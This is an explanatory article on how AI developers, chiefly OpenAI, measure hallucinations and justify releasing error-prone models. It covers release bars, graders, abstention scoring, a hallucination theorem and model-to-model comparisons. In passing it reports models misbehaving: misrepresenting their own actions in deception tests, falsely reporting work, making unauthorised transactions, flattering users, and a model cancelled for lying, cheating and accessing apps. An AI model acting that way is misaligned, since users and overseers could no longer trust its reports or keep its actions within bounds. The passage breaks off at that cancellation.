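# Releasing AI models known to make factual errors: how developers compare, stage and justify

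## What is decided when a flawed model is released

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, release them knowing that they will sometimes state falsehoods. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public free of charge on November 30, 2022, with a launch post that listed five known limitations. The first was that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022). More than a million people tried it within a few days, according to a sceptical commentary in Communications of the ACM, which also reported the same kinds of mistakes that earlier models had made.

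OpenAI justified the launch partly by what it hoped to learn. It described ChatGPT as a research preview and a step in "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive models and applying the lessons of each to the next. Users could flag bad answers in the interface, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits. The company also argued that the model was an improvement. It published two replies to a prompt asking about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a sibling model, described an enjoyable visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506. The comparison showed progress on one question, but OpenAI gave no error rate, so users could not tell how often ChatGPT was wrong on others.

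A factual error, also called a hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as true. Developers now measure these errors before a launch, so the people who approve a release usually have a fair idea of what is wrong with the model. They decide whether to offer it anyway, to whom, and under what conditions.

### Why a fluent model can be wrong

A language model predicts which word, or more precisely which fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds one fragment, then repeats the step on the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers build this ability in a first stage, called pretraining, by adjusting the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing.

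Nothing in the text a language model learns from marks which sentences are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) starts its explanation there. The model sees only examples of fluent language and learns whatever follows a regular pattern. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching brackets because these follow such patterns, but birthdays do not. OpenAI compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with each animal's date of birth, where even the most advanced algorithm would keep making errors because the dates are essentially random. A model can also invent a dissertation title that looks just like a real one. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of their team, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

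Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) told general readers that the system had "no yardstick for assessing accuracy". Web search has since provided a partial yardstick by letting chatbots compare their answers with web pages, but it helps only where someone has switched it on.

After pretraining comes a second stage, in which developers use human judgement to turn a text predictor into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally it tuned the chatbot to earn high scores. One might expect this to weed out falsehoods. OpenAI gave three reasons why it does so only in part:

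- The training has no source of truth. The reward model has learned what trainers prefer, and OpenAI noted that they prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive.
- Training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it could have answered correctly.
- A human's sample answer reflects what the human knows. If a trainer writes a correct reply about something the model has never learned, the model gets practice in answering confidently without knowledge.

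The problem of caution matters most for the release decision. A developer can train a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say it does not know, more or less often. The usual tests reward abstaining less often. If a test counts only correct answers, guessing can never lower a model's score. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that says it does not know gets none. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. It acknowledged in the same post that GPT-5, its new model at the time, still hallucinated.

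If both conclusions are right, developers partly choose the error rate of the models they release. They could cut false statements sharply by letting a model say "I don't know" far more often, but users would also lose some correct answers. No training method settles how many correct answers to give up for each error avoided.

### False statements, false reports and other harms

A model can make false statements about the world, such as giving the wrong year for a treaty, or about its own work, such as reporting a test it never ran. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the second kind as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A mismatch between the report and what happened is enough to meet this definition, without proof that the model meant to mislead anyone.

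One OpenAI test illustrates such a mismatch. The company removed the images from a set of questions about images and counted how often a model answered as though it could see them or otherwise misled the user. Its older reasoning model, o3, gave a deceptive response 87% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time, and OpenAI published that figure when it released the model. The questions were designed to trick the models, so neither figure describes everyday use.

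A model's report of completed work is harder to check than the year of a treaty, which a reader can look up in an encyclopedia. The user needs a record of what the model did, and someone who has handed over a long programming task may never read that record. False reports therefore do more harm as people delegate more work to models.

Bad advice to a person at risk of self-harm is another kind of problem, because a reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves may contain no false statements. OpenAI therefore judges such replies against its policies. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the company measures the share of the model's messages that comply with those policies. The document covers hallucinations in a separate section and false reports about the model's work under alignment, meaning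 how far a model behaves as its developer intends.

The categories overlap in practice. A wrong dose of a medicine, for example, is both a factual error and a danger to the patient. But each test has its own scale, so when a new model improves on one and gets worse on another, the results cannot be added up. Someone has to judge whether fewer invented facts make up for, say, slightly worse handling of hateful requests.

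### The options open to a developer

A developer that has found faults in a finished model can do more than approve or reject it:

- Release it to everyone, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022.
- Release it in stages, giving access to successively larger groups with checks in between. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a launch limited at first to businesses, so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems that the model might help attackers find.
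- Release it with limits on what it may do, or with other software watching over it.
- Hold it back for more work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra while promising to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The release followed in September.
- Cancel it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as reported by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.
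- Withdraw it after release. Meta took down its public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, within days in November 2022. A developer can also carry out a rollback, replacing the new model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

Limits can change a model's behaviour a good deal without any retraining. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks designed to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0%. The rate fell to 7.4% when OpenAI gave the same model a confirmation policy, an instruction on when it must stop and ask the user. The review therefore covers the model together with its instructions, filters and monitoring. A fault in the model alone may be tolerable in the whole product, but it may return if a customer uses the model without those additions.

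A developer can withdraw a model only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download a copy and run it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed such an open-weight model for the second time. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that the company wanted time for further safety tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted by Samaa TV. Developers who publish weights can rely much less on correcting errors after launch, because old copies keep working even if they publish a better version.

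A developer may also release a model to its own staff before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's staff use its models for programming, and a model with dangerous abilities can do damage inside the company. Before giving employees broad access to Astra as a coding agent, OpenAI ran alignment tests whose results could block its use, then restricted its deployment for an initial period.

In all these cases the developer makes the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. That procedure covers severe dangers, and an ordinary factual error would not trigger it. Others can narrow a release afterwards. The US Defense Department affirmed a ban on Anthropic's model Mythos on the day Astra's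 rollout began. Businesses that build products on a model make similar but smaller choices. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but OpenAI noted in 2025 that many requests made to its models through other companies' software do not use search. Those users get answers from the model's memory alone.

### Where the decision leaves a record

The launch post is the document most users are likely to see. It announces the model, describes what it does well, and often gives prices. It can also present factuality as one product feature among several. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, has a factuality heading between the headings for professional work and coding.

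The system card, in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release, including unfavorable results, goes into more detail. The space given to each topic in the Astra card gives some indication of OpenAI's priorities. Hallucinations take up about one page, alignment more than twenty, and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning nearly thirty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short statement released with the card, lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch, and factual error is not among them. One of the seven is a regression, a result on which the new model does worse than the model it is compared with. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI disclosed this and released the model.

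Unlike both of these, a safety framework is something a developer writes in advance, for models that do not yet exist. OpenAI's framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tracked categories as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could invent a large share of its citations without coming near a threshold in any of these categories. A model that crosses a threshold can also still be released. When Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened its protections and went ahead with the release.

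These records can change after release. The log in the Astra card notes that OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test nearly three weeks after launch because it had found a misconfiguration. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had also taken down the launch post and put it back with different figures that seemed to favour Astra, and that some figures kept changing afterwards. OpenAI said the removal had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Anyone who wants to know what the company had measured when it decided to release the model needs the version from that day.

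### Absolute and relative release bars

A release bar is the standard a model must meet before it is released. An absolute bar is a fixed limit. Suppose a company building an assistant for pharmacists allows false claims in at most 1% of the assistant's answers to a set of dosage questions. A model that errs in 3% of its answers fails, even if the previous version erred in 10%.

A relative bar measures the new model against a comparator, which can be its predecessor, a rival model, a person, or no AI at all. Suppose the maker of a general chatbot requires a new model to give no more false answers than the old one on the same 1,000 questions. If the old model gave 120 false answers and the new one gives 100, the new one passes.

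The rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. If the pharmacists' assistant went from making errors in 0.2% of answers to 0.8%, it would still meet the fixed limit despite being four times as likely to be wrong.

A developer that sets an absolute limit on factual errors has to justify the number and find a suitable measure to apply it to, which is difficult. OpenAI tested Astra's factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported errors. The company warned that error rates on these conversations would be much higher than in ordinary use, so users would learn very little from a limit of 1% or 10% on that test. A comparison between two models on the same questions is easier to interpret, although it may favor the newer model if the questions were chosen because older models got them wrong.

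A relative bar avoids the need to choose a number, but it is easy to meet if the comparator is poor. A developer that can choose its comparator after seeing the results can nearly always find one to beat. Companies do not always make clear which kind of bar they have used. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes of checking that the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", which sounds like a fixed limit, but the result it reports in that passage is that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better.

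## How factual errors are counted before release

Both kinds of release bar depend on a count of errors, and OpenAI explains in its system cards how it makes that count. It collects prompts, has the new model answer them, and passes the answers to a second model, the grader, which picks out the factual claims and checks them on the web. OpenAI then reports how many were wrong. Its choices at each step can change the result substantially, even if the model stays the same.

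### Choosing the prompts

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for factual errors in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 that December, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives separate results for five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five.

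A representative sample comes close to what ordinary users meet, but it yields few errors to study once models improve. By May 2026 OpenAI had moved to harder material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on three sets:

- Factuality-heavy prompts, the primary set, which represent the ChatGPT conversations that depend most on facts.
- User-flagged failures, which are de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error.
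- High-stakes prompts, meaning difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

OpenAI used the same sets in August for an update to ChatGPT, documented in *GPT-5.6* (2026). In both cards, OpenAI warned that it had selected cases where the model is most likely to hallucinate, and that the results "do not reflect production prevalence" (how often errors occur in everyday use).

A model's measured error rate can vary widely depending on which conversations are tested. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives false answers in 30% of hard conversations, which make up 5% of all conversations, and in 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 3.4%, but a test of only the hard conversations would give 30%. Both figures are correct, and nobody can convert one to the other without knowing how common the hard conversations are.

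The user-flagged set contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it misses an invented court case that fooled the user. Yet OpenAI used only this set for several of its 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra and the models covered by OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI measured whether the model made any factual error in these conversations and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. A model that avoids the flagged error but makes a new one fails only the first measure.

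To estimate everyday rates of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misconduct per 100,000 replies. It described the rate of fabricated facts as very low, and warned that the grader for this category has lower precision, so a larger share of the replies it flags contain no fabrication. When the company checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 itself, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

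Outsiders may be able to make similar estimates from public data. OpenAI found that rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, predicted the rates in its own traffic surprisingly well. The most common behaviours were about ten thousand times as frequent as the rarest. Detecting rare behaviours requires large samples, though. With 100,000 replies, a tester has at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more cases only if the true rate is about 0.003% or higher.

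Error counts depend on the model's settings as well as the prompts. For its launch post, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2's factuality with search enabled and reasoning effort at the maximum. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting offered to users, saying that this covers the vast majority of use. Tests at the lowest setting are more relevant to someone who wants a quick answer from a free account.

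### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer can be right on most points and wrong on one, so a grader needs to check its claims individually. The GPT-5 system card describes a two-step method for doing this, which OpenAI used on two public sets of prompts. LongFact contains questions, written by a language model, that ask for detailed answers about people, places or broader topics. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model first listed all the factual claims in each answer, leaving out any that were irrelevant to the prompt. Another copy of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer, searched the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

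The claim-level error rate, the share of individual factual claims that are false, depends on how finely the grader divides the text. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine" contains one error, because her second prize was in chemistry. A grader that counts the birthplace, the birth year and each prize separately finds one false claim in four, or 25%. A grader that treats the birth as one claim and the prizes as another finds one in two, or 50%. A model can also lower the rate by padding its answer. Adding four obvious truths to the sentence halves the first figure to 12.5% without correcting the error.

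Graders can also weigh errors by severity. In the GPT-5 card, the claim-level rate includes minor and major errors, while the response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one major error. By May 2026 OpenAI was reporting the share of answers with at least one factual error, without mentioning severity. Response-level figures from 2025 and 2026 may therefore differ because of the definition, so comparing them directly makes little sense.

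### Claim-level and response-level rates

A low claim-level rate can go with a much higher response-level rate. Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being false, independently of the others. An answer with n claims is then free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of claims are wrong and each answer contains ten claims, 9.6% of answers contain at least one error. With 50 claims per answer, 39.5% do.

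Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and list of publications all wrong. If 1,000 answers contain ten claims each and 100 of those claims are false, the share of answers with an error can range from 1%, when the false claims are all in the same ten answers, to 10%, when no two are in the same answer. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the top of this range.

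OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, in the GPT-5 card, provides measurements to compare with the formula. It gives the number of correct claims per answer, from which we can calculate the total number of claims. The fourth column below applies the formula to that total.

| Model | False claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with an error, if independent | Answers with a major error, measured |
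|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The measured rates are between a third and a sixth of the calculated ones. Part of the gap must come from the definition, since the last column does not count answers with only minor errors. Clustering and variation in answer length probably explain some of the rest. These averages cannot show how much each cause contributes. The formula helps explain why the two rates differ, but it is not a reliable way to convert one published figure into the other.

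Whether the claim-level or response-level error rate matters more depends on the use. The claim-level rate is more relevant to someone looking up a single date. A lawyer who files a whole memo needs every claim in it to be right, so the response-level rate matters more. OpenAI noted when it launched GPT-5.2 that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the response-level rate from that launch as 6.2%, the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers that contained at least one error.

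### How accurate the graders are

All these rates are calculated as if the grader's verdicts were correct. OpenAI acknowledged at the GPT-5.2 launch that the models it uses to detect errors "may make errors themselves". Their error rate depends heavily on the task.

Graders do best on short answers when they have a reference answer to compare with. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) tested a Gemini grader against two people on 400 such answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.93 between the grader and one person and 0.97 between the grader and the other. It was 0.95 between the two people, so the grader was about as reliable as a person. The grader agreed with people about equally well on GPT-4o's answers and on its own model's, which eases the worry that graders favour their own answers.

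In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of 4,160 responses to factual questions. This suggests that the choice between these graders makes little difference to the results, although both could make the same mistake.

The grader agrees with people less often when it has to judge whether an incomplete or loosely worded answer is good enough. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with people on legal questions that had official answers. The two agreed in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% the grader rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected. As a result, people marked 28.0% of the answers wrong, while the grader marked 37.9% wrong.

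Other graders are too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that explains university policy to students, people gave its answers an average of 1.24 out of 2 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 gave them 1.44. Their grades agreed little (kappa was 0.144). A lenient grader can change a study's conclusion. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how models respond to misinformation, the effect being tested was statistically significant when people graded the replies but not when a model did. Two of the human graders also gave the same grade to only 70% of the 60 replies they both marked.

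The evidence is mixed for long answers, the closest case to OpenAI's tests. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its grader was 94% accurate on long answers and 92% on short ones, based on a check of 500 facts in total. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether graders could pick the more factual of two long answers. Two graders built on GPT-4o matched the known right choice 63% and 78% of the time, although they differed only in their instructions and in how the researchers extracted the verdict. Every grader improved when given a fact-checking tool, and the graders with tools did better than human annotators.

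That last result lends some support to OpenAI's defense of its own grader. The GPT-5 card reports that people who independently judged the claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. This is plausible, but the 75% is hard to interpret. On the production prompts, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims as false, depending on the model. In a sample like that, errors caught only by the grader could not explain disagreement on a quarter of the claims. Either OpenAI checked a sample with more doubtful claims, or people often rejected claims that the grader had accepted.

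Small grader errors matter more as models get better. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If a model makes 40 false claims in 1,000, the grader flags about 51 claims. If the next model makes only 20, the grader flags about 36. The true error rate has halved, but the measured rate has fallen by only about 30%, and even a flawless model would have a measured error rate of 2%. A grader that is equally accurate on both models therefore tends to understate progress. If the new model's style makes the grader flag fewer claims, the results could show progress that didn't happen.

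Outsiders can check little of this without details of how the tests were run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations, and mentioned the internal hallucination benchmark.

### Counting answers the model declines to give

Tests with short answers avoid some of the grading problems but leave open how to count questions a model declines to answer. OpenAI compared two small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that each have one right answer. The first three rows below give OpenAI's results, and the others are derived from them.

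| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many false answers. The conditional hallucination rate divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not get right, which measures how often it guesses when it does not know. The rate is 26 out of 78 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75 out of 76 for o4-mini. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer also puts gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, well ahead. However, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 on this last measure, higher than either model.

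Which model ranks higher depends on the measure. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong on the same test, which leaves 5% abstentions. Its conditional hallucination rate is 89%, compared with the small model's 33%, because it guessed at most of the questions it could not answer. Yet it answered more than twice as many correctly. If each error loses one point, it scores 15 and the small model scores −4. If each error loses three points, it scores −65 and the small model scores −56. A developer that picks a measure is therefore judging how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

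Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech propose making that view explicit in the research paper behind OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination. They suggest telling the model in each test question to answer only if it is more than t confident, since a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 at 90%. A model given the penalty in advance can adjust how often it guesses, which neither GPT-5 model could do in the recalculation above.

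Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to t = 0, where a wrong guess loses no points. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives at most partial credit. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing when unsure.

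### What theory says about the errors

The same paper also explains why a model makes errors in the first place. Its main theorem concerns the base model, the product of pretraining before any human feedback. The theorem divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes in the model's favour that its training text contains no errors. It then considers the task of classifying statements as valid or erroneous, when half are drawn from the valid text and half at random from E. The base model can serve as the classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting the rest.

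In its simplest form, for a model that writes without a prompt, the result is

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. The paper argues that δ is normally small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining optimizes those predictions.

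The proof starts from the task's even split between valid statements and errors, which makes twice the classification error rate equal to the share of errors accepted plus the share of valid text rejected. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| of coming out of the model, so the model generates these errors at least as often as their share of E. Rejected valid text also leads to generated errors, because if the model gives too little probability to true statements, the missing probability has to go somewhere. Good calibration keeps it from going to the accepted statements, and the rejected valid ones can together hold no more than |V|/|E| of it, so the rest goes to errors.

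For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the classifier has no way to distinguish the right date from the others and is wrong nearly half the time. The generation error rate for such people therefore approaches 100%, unless the model abstains.

Facts that appear only once in training allow a more precise estimate of the error rate. The method builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If many birthdays appear just once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts of this kind is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus some corrections.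 If that share is 20%, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The corrections matter when there are few training examples. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It lowers the bound by half a percentage point with a billion examples and by almost twelve points with a million. In the birthday example, a million examples would leave a guaranteed minimum error rate of less than 8%, even before subtracting δ. The paper also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the bound, so the bound cannot be raised much.

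The theorem rules out a base model that is both well calibrated and free of errors on facts it could not learn. It does not prove that a released model must hallucinate. The paper's own counterexample is a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is a poor model of language. Later training can break the calibration, which leaves a developer free to train the model to abstain. In OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

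The theorem also counts a wrong birthday and a wrong dose alike, however much each error matters. Its definition of an error is only loosely tied to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper allows errors to mean plausible falsehoods, but it still assumes that the training text is entirely correct. Real training text contains mistakes, which a model can repeat, so the paper predicts that actual error rates will be higher than its bound.

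The claim about test scores has weaker support than the theorem. It is easy to prove that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but the paper offers no experiment on whether developers' pursuit of such scores is the main reason hallucinations survive later training. Vempala told an audience that the work is "entirely theoretical". Researchers could test the claim directly by training two copies of the same model, one with right-or-wrong scoring and the other with penalties for errors, and comparing how often each makes false claims in ordinary conversations.

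## Comparison with the developer's previous model

Developers usually justify releasing a model that makes errors by pointing out that it makes fewer than the one it replaces. People will ask ChatGPT questions whichever model it runs on, so a more accurate replacement should give them fewer false answers.

This is a good argument if both models are tested in the same way and the new model is compared with the one people would otherwise be using. It doesn't help when the new model does better on one test and worse on another. OpenAI faced that problem in four release decisions between April 2025 and November 2026, and released the model in three of them.

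### o3 answered more questions and made more errors

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI tested them and the earlier model in the series, o1, on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, designed to provoke hallucinations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the results in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The last two rows below are calculated from those results, assuming that both published rates are shares of all the questions.

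| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 31 | 26 | −12 |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because small models know less about the world. OpenAI had no such explanation for o3, which hallucinated twice as often as its predecessor. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones, and wrote that finding the cause would take more research.

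The figures fit that description. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 92 and o1 only 63. About a quarter of o1's attempts were wrong. At that rate o3 would have made 23 errors, but it made 33. Overall, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so its extra attempts seem to have been wrong more often than right. This would be expected if o1 had been declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

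That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone collecting leads to check later might accept it, but someone copying biographical details into a court filing should not.

OpenAI could not have justified this release by saying that the new models hallucinated less, but it had other reasons to release them. The models could use tools while reasoning, for example to search the web, run Python code or crop an image. Willison considered this the most interesting new ability. He doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had shared hardly any details of the test. One internal test designed to provoke errors is also weak evidence about ordinary use, especially for models that can look things up.

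The decision also affected the next comparison. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 four months later, it reported that major errors had fallen from 22.0% of answers with o3 to 4.8%. A model that gets worse on some measure makes its successor's improvement look larger, and because OpenAI left o1 out of the comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain only made up for o3 doing worse than o1.

### GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer factual errors but did worse on self-harm

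On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, its everyday ChatGPT model, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI found that Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three of its prompt sets, and that Luna reduced them by over 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

The way OpenAI chose its prompts could exaggerate such gains. If two models each got 10% of all questions wrong, but their errors were unrelated, then on a test made up only of the older model's known errors, the older model would be wrong every time and the newer one 10% of the time. The error rate would appear to fall by 90% although neither model is better. OpenAI's set of user-flagged conversations carries a milder form of this risk, because the errors come from several earlier models and a model does not always repeat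 a mistake when asked again. Sol also improved by about as much on the factuality-heavy set, which OpenAI designed to represent a kind of conversation rather than to collect past failures. Selection is therefore unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

The results on simulated self-harm conversations showed the opposite. OpenAI designed this test to be hard, using adversarial simulated users and situations that earlier models had handled poorly, so the rates are much worse than in ordinary use. OpenAI's table covers six models, and the last column here is the remainder.

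| Model | Messages that comply | Messages that violate policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% | 8.9% |

Sol violated the policy three times as often as the June update but about 40% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant as first launched, so whether it was an improvement depends on which version it is compared with.

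OpenAI was right to use the June update as the comparator, because people would have gone on using that model if OpenAI had done nothing in August. It called the result a statistically significant regression. Other comparisons in the same document are less consistent. The tables for health questions compare Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant without mentioning either update, and the table for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, includes the May update but not the June one. OpenAI notes that its comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models, but readers cannot always tell which versions those were.

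OpenAI released Sol anyway because, in online experiments with real users, it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. These results conflicted with the first kind of evidence, and OpenAI had not resolved the conflict when it released the model. It promised to investigate the cause and to keep monitoring after launch.

Online evidence could well deserve more weight than a simulation, since it concerns the people the policy is meant to protect. How much more depends on the size of the experiment, which OpenAI did not give alongside the result. If one reply in 10,000 were undesirable under the old model, an experiment with about 80,000 replies from each model would have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate. Detecting a 20% increase in the rate would take more than four million replies from each. ChatGPT has enough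 traffic for either experiment, so OpenAI may have had a convincing result, but "no increase observed" could describe a large experiment or a small one.

OpenAI does not mention another possible explanation for the disagreement. The compliance score rose from 85.2% to 96.7% between the May and June updates. If OpenAI had tuned the June update on conversations much like those in the test, the score would overstate how well that update handled real users, and Sol would compare better with it in practice than in the simulation. OpenAI could check this by running both models on a fresh set of simulated conversations.

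These results don't settle how to weigh fewer factual errors against more bad replies to people at risk. The 60% reduction probably affects far more conversations. But a message that encourages self-harm is more serious than an invented date, and most users who gain from greater accuracy would not bear the additional risk. OpenAI avoided making that trade-off explicitly by concluding from the online experiments that the risk had probably not increased.

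### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next two decisions concern models' false reports about their own work more than false statements about the world. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release on September 28. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected a major improvement, particularly on tasks carried out without human help.

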